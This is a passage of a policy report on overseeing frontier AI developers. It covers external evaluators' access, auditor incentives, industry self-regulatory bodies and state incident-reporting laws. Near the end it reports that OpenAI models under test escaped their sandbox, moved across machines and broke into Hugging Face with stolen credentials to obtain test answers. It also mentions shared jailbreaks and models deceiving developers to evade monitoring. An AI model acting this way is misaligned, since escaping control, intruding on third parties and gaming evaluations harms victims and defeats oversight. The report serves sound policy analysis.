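Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He considers the four evaluators good choices but says the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

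| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Illinois auditor from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety-case documents | Everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
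| Who publishes the report | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce, for released models only | The developer |

Assessors' contact with staff is one of the main disputes. Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

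Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but could also keep an important finding out of the report. Apollo Research may still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Illinois doesn't give its auditors this right, and only requires the developer to describe and justify its own redactions.

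OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors make them public. This is one of the seven principles summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but there is less reason for one when an assessor finds that the company broke a promise.

Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those are the models Apollo Research worries about most, so the public may not hear about some of the most important findings. The full findings of this voluntary assessment go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For the compulsory assessment in Illinois, the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted report.

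### What access and redaction did to one finding

METR's work at Anthropic shows how an outsider with access to private information can identify imprecise public claims. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but readers without access to the private report could not have known how close to two the estimate was.

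METR published its own assessment in November, with much of the evidence redacted. A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

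The concern about speeding up competitors is reasonable, but it does not justify withholding the evidence from every public authority. Tax offices and bank supervisors routinely handle commercially sensitive figures. A law could require the evaluator to give the complete report to a small number of officials with suitable security, and let the company redact the public copy. Under a voluntary agreement, METR has no power to give officials the complete report.

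Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct its work. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes discussed in the updated review. This was useful but depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

Funding for evaluators is a separate problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

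### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

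Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years and kept the rest in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery |
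| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Not routinely | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% |
| Does accuracy affect the fee? | No | Yes, in the second year |

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, were essential. Engineers took the same reading at the same chimney or waste pipe soon after the auditor did. Neither the plant nor the auditor knew in advance which readings the engineers would repeat. The researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system, so they could compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution.

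Under the old system, the audits were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Some auditors probably never took the measurement, since the usual fee was too low to pay for a proper audit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives, so replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved the problem.

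The researchers also measured emissions at all the plants at the end and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system. This modest reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

Because a lottery decided which plants entered the new system, differences between the plants are very unlikely to explain the results. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment of auditors might achieve much less without the back-checks. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

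### The breast implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. Under EU law, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a member state authorises to check manufacturers. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to assess its quality system.

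TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the company's purchase records, which would have shown that it was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

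A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body, such as TÜV Rheinland, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. It had to take all the necessary steps only once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The Court also held that the law aimed to protect patients, but it let each country decide whether patients could claim compensation from a negligent certifier.

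National courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another case in 2020 that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then many of the women had waited more than ten years. The EU had meanwhile changed its rules, and notified bodies must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

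Illinois's audit has some of the same weaknesses. Like TÜV Rheinland, the auditor will mainly assess procedures, and the developer will know when the auditor is coming. A company that wanted to hide a weak classifier could run a better one during the audit. The auditor could guard against this by sending unannounced test requests through ordinary customer accounts and by comparing the classifier's logs with its computing bills. The Act neither requires nor forbids such checks. It also leaves unclear whether victims could sue a careless auditor, since it gives them no new right to sue but preserves their rights under other laws.

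### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would give private bodies a larger role than checking compliance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out one such proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a required result and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one regulator and obey its rules. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the result.

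The government might require weapons classifiers to let through no more than 1% of dangerous requests. One private regulator might insist on a particular design, while another might let developers choose their own and test it every week. Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire, and would have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods of supervision.

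Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, just as the plants in Gujarat had with their auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a regulator is too lenient and withdraw its licence. That could work for the 1% limit, which officials can test, but it would work badly for catastrophes, which should be too rare for officials to use them to tell a lenient regulator from a strict one.

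California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let AI developers seek voluntary certification from private bodies designated by the Attorney General. Certification would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Later bills call such bodies independent verification organisations. The legal protection gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a bad certificate more harmful. If a certifier misses a serious problem, as TÜV Rheinland did, the victims may lose their claim against the developer as well. A safer version would cancel the protection whenever the developer had withheld information from the certifier.

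### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, which removes the crudest conflict of interest. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to please the developer, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat. The ban on financial interests may not help much either, because the Act does not define "financial interest". Accenture, for instance, has a joint business group with Anthropic that helps companies adopt Claude. Whether that counts as a financial interest in Anthropic is arguable, but it gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

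The state could fix this fairly easily. The Act already makes large frontier developers share the cost of administering it, so the legislature could add the cost of the audits to what they pay and let the emergency management agency assign the auditors. A developer could object to a particular auditor for security reasons, as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff, but it would have to explain the objection to the agency.

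Perhaps five or ten organisations are qualified, so a lottery would be less random than it was in Gujarat, and some of the organisations will already have worked for the developer. Auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Assigning them for about three years at a time would keep some of that knowledge without letting the developer decide whether to renew the contract.

Back-checks should be easier for AI than for chimneys in one respect, because a second team can send the same requests to the same version of a classifier and expect similar results. The agency might repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests and stop assigning work to auditors whose results it could not reproduce. To do this, it would have to require developers to keep old model versions and logs. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has also said that repeatable tests and evaluators'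 expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and an instrument for measuring compliance with it. An AI auditor can establish whether a classifier was running or whether an executive signed a risk assessment, but two honest auditors may still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and better incentives will not resolve that disagreement. The first compulsory audits should therefore focus on facts that a second auditor could confirm, and list judgements separately.

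The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because a regulator that could shut them down received honest reports. Illinois's Attorney General can seek fines but will receive a report that the developer has already redacted. A small amendment would give the Attorney General the full report, and without it even a perfectly independent auditor might have little effect.

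## Industry bodies that make and enforce rules under a public regulator

Several American industries have a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for the companies in its industry, inspects them and fines them. An outside auditor can report that a developer broke its framework, but cannot order the developer to do anything. The companies fund the organisation, and the law usually makes them join. The government agency that oversees it approves its rules, hears appeals and can step in if it does too little. Hadfield and Clark proposed competing private regulators, but an industry normally has only one self-regulatory organisation, so companies cannot look for a more lenient one.

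An industry body for AI could require every member to run weapons classifiers on all public traffic. Engineers from member companies would help write the rule, and an agency would approve it. The body could then fine a developer that switched its classifiers off for a week, even if the developer's own framework had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The alarm software in its control room had failed, so its operators did not realise what was happening. The outage spread to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body founded in 1968, had standards for running the grid. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several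 of them, but the standards were voluntary and NERC could not fine anyone.

In 2005 Congress let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify an industry body whose standards would be binding. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

A later standard on physical security shows how the two bodies work together. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC ordered NERC to propose a standard within 90 days. A team of industry specialists drafted it and the industry voted on it. NERC sorts voters into groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, and weights the votes so that a group with many members cannot dominate the others. A standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's board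 then adopted the text and sent it to FERC, which approved it in November. The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, but FERC thought that word was too unclear, so NERC removed it.

FERC itself could not delete the word, because it cannot write the text of a standard. It can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular topic. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that FERC also cannot impose consequences if NERC responds inadequately.

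The substation standard is quite similar to an own-framework duty. Each owner of a critical substation has to assess the threats to it, write a security plan and carry it out. An unaffiliated reviewer examines the plan, and an owner that rejects the reviewer's advice must record why. An AI body could have developers' frameworks reviewed in the same way.

NERC and its regional partners audit the companies. The 2005 law allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that has since risen with inflation. NERC files each penalty with FERC, and it takes effect about a month later unless FERC decides to review it. In 2019 one utility had to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

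Mandatory standards help only with problems that someone has written a standard for. After a cold spell in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that operators protect their equipment from freezing, but neither body made this compulsory. In February 2021 the plants froze again, millions of Texans lost power and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements six months later.

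### How the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and penalties

Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the American public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has about 3,000 members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

When FINRA wants a new rule, its board approves a draft and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or begin a longer review, which can bring the total to 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's existing rules, a power that FERC lacks over NERC's standards. According to Thomas, the SEC rarely edits FINRA's rules.

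Penalties also go through several stages. If FINRA's investigators accuse a firm of misleading its customers and the firm does not settle, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to a second FINRA committee, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC reviews the evidence afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it. The firm usually does not have to pay a fine while the SEC considers its appeal.

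Most FINRA cases end in a settlement. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine, FINRA's largest, and about $13 million to customers over service outages and misleading information. FINRA can also expel a firm, which largely puts it out of business. No American AI law gives anyone comparable power over a developer.

### Peer pressure among nuclear operators

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged the whole nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO was influential because each operator's future depended on the worst operator.

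Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, watches the operators at work, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO cannot fine anyone and keeps the ratings from the public, but it presents them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive whose plant did badly has to face competitors and colleagues who know about the poor rating and have good reason to worry about it.

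A poor rating also costs an operator money. American operators buy most of their property insurance from a mutual company they own together, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The final threat is intervention by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO has twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

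That threat seems to have been necessary. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can compare American plants with similar ones outside INPO because every operator joined. The system also missed acid damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another FirstEnergy plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

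### Responsible Care and the lack of sanctions

The chemical industry tried something similar without a regulator overseeing it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices.

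The codes required companies to organise certain activities but didn't set specific results for them to achieve. For example, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could choose how much to reduce and how. It assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes.

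King and Lenox tested the programme in a study published in 2000, using the federal Toxics Release Inventory to compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. In one analysis, members improved more slowly. In a second, which removed fixed differences between companies, there was no statistically significant difference. If peer pressure and shared advice were enough, members should have improved faster.

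Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found weaknesses in this evidence. The second analysis was imprecise because few plants changed their membership status. Plants' reports of changes in output were also unreliable, since a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so a simple comparison could confuse its effect with existing differences between members and non-members. The study dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

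They found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7–9% higher than that of comparable plants. The average plant was improving by 6% a year, so joining set a plant back by more than a year. These results depend heavily on the adjustments. In the raw figures, members' air pollution fell by 11.8% a year and non-members' by only 2.6%. The adjusted comparison is more informative because the two groups differed in size, products and the federal rules they faced.

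There is some evidence that members did reduce accidents, perhaps because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. The programme also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced "spillovers", the damage one company's troubles do to the rest of the industry. Companies could therefore benefit from the programme even if it did little to reduce pollution.

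In 2002, the industry responded to the critical findings by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). The findings therefore do not show how the revised scheme performed, but they suggest that an AI body should not rely on members to assess themselves.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members study safety methods together and publish what they consider good practice.

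In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members also signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If someone found a jailbreak that defeated OpenAI's weapons classifier, OpenAI could warn Anthropic before the same person tried it on Claude. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

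This is useful work, but the Frontier Model Forum says that sharing between companies is voluntary. OpenAI would not have to send the warning, and Anthropic would not have to fix its classifier. The Forum has no binding rules, inspectors or fines, and no agency supervises it. An April 2026 Lawfare article described the Forum as partial groundwork for a self-regulatory organisation, but noted that xAI was not a member.

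| | Must companies join? | Who checks them? | What can happen to a company that falls short? | Which public agency stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Its standards bind them by law | NERC and regional bodies | Fines | FERC |
| FINRA | Yes | FINRA | Fines, expulsion | SEC |
| INPO | In practice, to get insurance | INPO, with staff from other companies | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | NRC |
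| Responsible Care before 2002 | Only to stay in the trade association | The company itself | Expulsion in theory | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Nobody | No formal penalty | None |

### Proposals for an AI body in 2026

The idea of a FINRA for AI gained influential supporters within a few months. Thomas proposed one in April and reports that Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body that would test the most powerful models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that this body could slow the industry down if necessary. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a board of independent technical experts under federal oversight. Industry would fund the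 body, which would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (cited in Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). According to Thomas, the body would report to the SEC. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred the proposal to direct government regulation. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters.

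The government's version then stalled. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to create a standards body without government oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

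The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. 李's Chinese-language summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could make safety frameworks easier to compare. The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself, and they did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers at first. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out either.

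A few days after that report, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it alongside the three founders of the planned authority. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is staying with self-regulation. The Accord covers more of the leading companies than the planned authority would, but it does not create a regulator that can punish them.

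### Would the companies control it?

An industry body that depends on companies for its money and expertise may end up serving them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies could write rules too weak to protect the public, or rules that only they can afford to follow. For example, requiring a $50 million evaluation before each release might keep out start-ups while doing little for safety.

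Thomas proposes a board on which independent members have a majority of two or three seats, similar to FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The companies would elect the industry members together instead of each having its own seat. New board members would need support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto them. The agency would also decide which developers had to join.

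These measures should help, but a majority of independent members cannot do much if they depend on the companies' engineers to explain test results. Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud until 2008, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, whose inspections missed the fraud. The SEC also missed it despite repeated warnings, so direct government regulation would not necessarily have done better. The AI industry body would need its own technical staff, and Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. He argues that Congress has never let an ordinary agency pay such salaries but has repeatedly created industry-funded bodies that can.

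He would raise the money by charging companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. This would only partly work, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models.

Critics on the right and left have also questioned whether such bodies are accountable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports creating one for AI, but recalls the newspaper's earlier argument that they are opaque private bodies with powers that belong to government. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts a narrow role for them, but not as a substitute for public oversight. The supervising agency should therefore be able to inspect developers and write a rule itself when the industry body fails to, and the Texas freeze shows that it also has to use these powers.

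### Antitrust law and competing developers

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some made for good reasons. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to boycott any cloud company that served a developer without weapons classifiers, that developer could sue them. King and Lenox mention the same law as one reason the chemical association had so little power to punish its members.

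Supervision by a regulator can solve much of this problem. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut off a broker without giving the broker a reason, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a claim over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. The second case also shows the limits of supervision, since investors had paid artificially high commissions for decades with the SEC's permission.

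An exemption for AI should therefore be narrow. Senators Banks and Schiff proposed one in July 2026 for laboratories that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). This exemption would make it safer for OpenAI to warn Anthropic about a jailbreak. But an agreement to delay new models would also reduce competition, so if a delay is necessary, a public agency should order or approve it.

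### Can it work with so few members?

FINRA's ten industry governors represent about 3,000 firms. A board of the same size for AI would have nearly one industry seat for every company that has published a safety framework. Thomas would start with developers of models trained on at least 10^26 operations, which would leave even fewer members. Expelling a member could remove a model that millions of people use, so the threat of expulsion might not be credible.

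Having few members also has advantages. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's theory that cooperation is easier in small groups, because a large member may benefit enough to bear most of the cost itself. A dozen chief executives can know each other's records, as the nuclear executives did. Thomas adds that developers will want the body to examine their rivals, so at least one of them will usually support enforcing a given rule.

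However, nuclear operators were mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they did not lose customers by helping a badly run plant. AI companies compete directly, and one may gain customers when another has a serious incident. They would share the nuclear operators' motive only if they expected a disaster at one company to bring strict rules or a shutdown for all of them. A regulator could strengthen that motive by warning that it would tighten the rules for everyone after a serious failure. It could also use lighter penalties than expulsion, such as requiring extra tests before a company's next release.

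### How much power can a private body have?

The US Constitution allows Congress to give government power to private organisations only if they remain subordinate to a public body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a public commission approved them.

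It is still disputed how closely a public regulator must supervise such a body. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that gave a private authority power over horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the Commission the power to change them. In 2024 another appeals court held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier asks whether an AI body could survive such challenges.

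Thomas thinks an industry body could lawfully make and enforce AI rules if the supervising agency approved every rule, could write its own when the body failed to, and could enforce the rules directly. Companies could appeal the body's decisions to the agency and then to a court. This arrangement should satisfy most of the objections courts have raised so far, but it would slow down rulemaking. If an AI rule took as long as FINRA's slowest ones, developers could release several new models before it took effect. The agency could reduce the delay by approving a general rule on testing once and letting the body update the individual tests. A court might object, however, if an update changed what companies had to achieve.

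The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning largely avoids the constitutional problem because it would have no public power. For the same reason, a member could probably leave when a rule became expensive. A state could make some of the rules binding by incorporating a particular edition of them into its law, as American agencies do with technical standards. Companies would then have to follow those rules even if they left the authority, and the authority could not weaken them without the state's agreement.

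## Reports, model access and staff disclosures to public authorities

A public authority can enforce a safety framework only if it finds out what happens inside the company. It can learn this from incident reports, the company's risk assessments, employees, or its own tests of the models. The usefulness of each source depends on what information the law makes available through it and what powers the officials who receive that information have.

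### Incident reports

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
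- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. If criminals stole the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, none of the three laws would clearly require a report until somebody was hurt. Under the EU Code of Practice, the theft alone would require a report.

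The deadlines also differ. New York's are in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), and Illinois's are in the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. Kodama and Chen list the EU Code's deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
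| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it did | The developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that it happened | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
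| Start of the duty | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so California's Office of Emergency Services might not hear about the incident until two weeks later. New York and Illinois count the reporting deadline from when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for the company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

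A Californian report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The developer may add to it later but doesn't have to. The EU Code requires an analysis of the root cause and the corrective measures, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

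California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not expressly let the Office demand more documents, test the model or order the developer to stop using it. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report, but must first learn that a report was due.

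### California's summaries of internal use

A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before its release. Large frontier developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

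Suppose a company lets hundreds of AI agents write code on its own network. Its risk assessment might run to 80 pages and describe several times when agents got around a restriction. The company could summarise this for the state in two pages. A misleading summary would be illegal, but SB 53 does not specify how much detail the summary needs, so a vague one might be legal.

Few people will read the summaries, because the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The provision of SB 53 that expressly allows the Office to pass on incident reports and employees' disclosures does not mention them. New York lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies and tells it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California should probably do the same, since its emergency planners may not have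 the expertise to notice a weak assessment.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

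Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI then publicly disclosed its models' role. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

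Snow was right about most of the definition. There were no known deaths or injuries, and no known damage came close to $1 billion. But the part about deception does not require an injury. KQED overlooked that part when it reported that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

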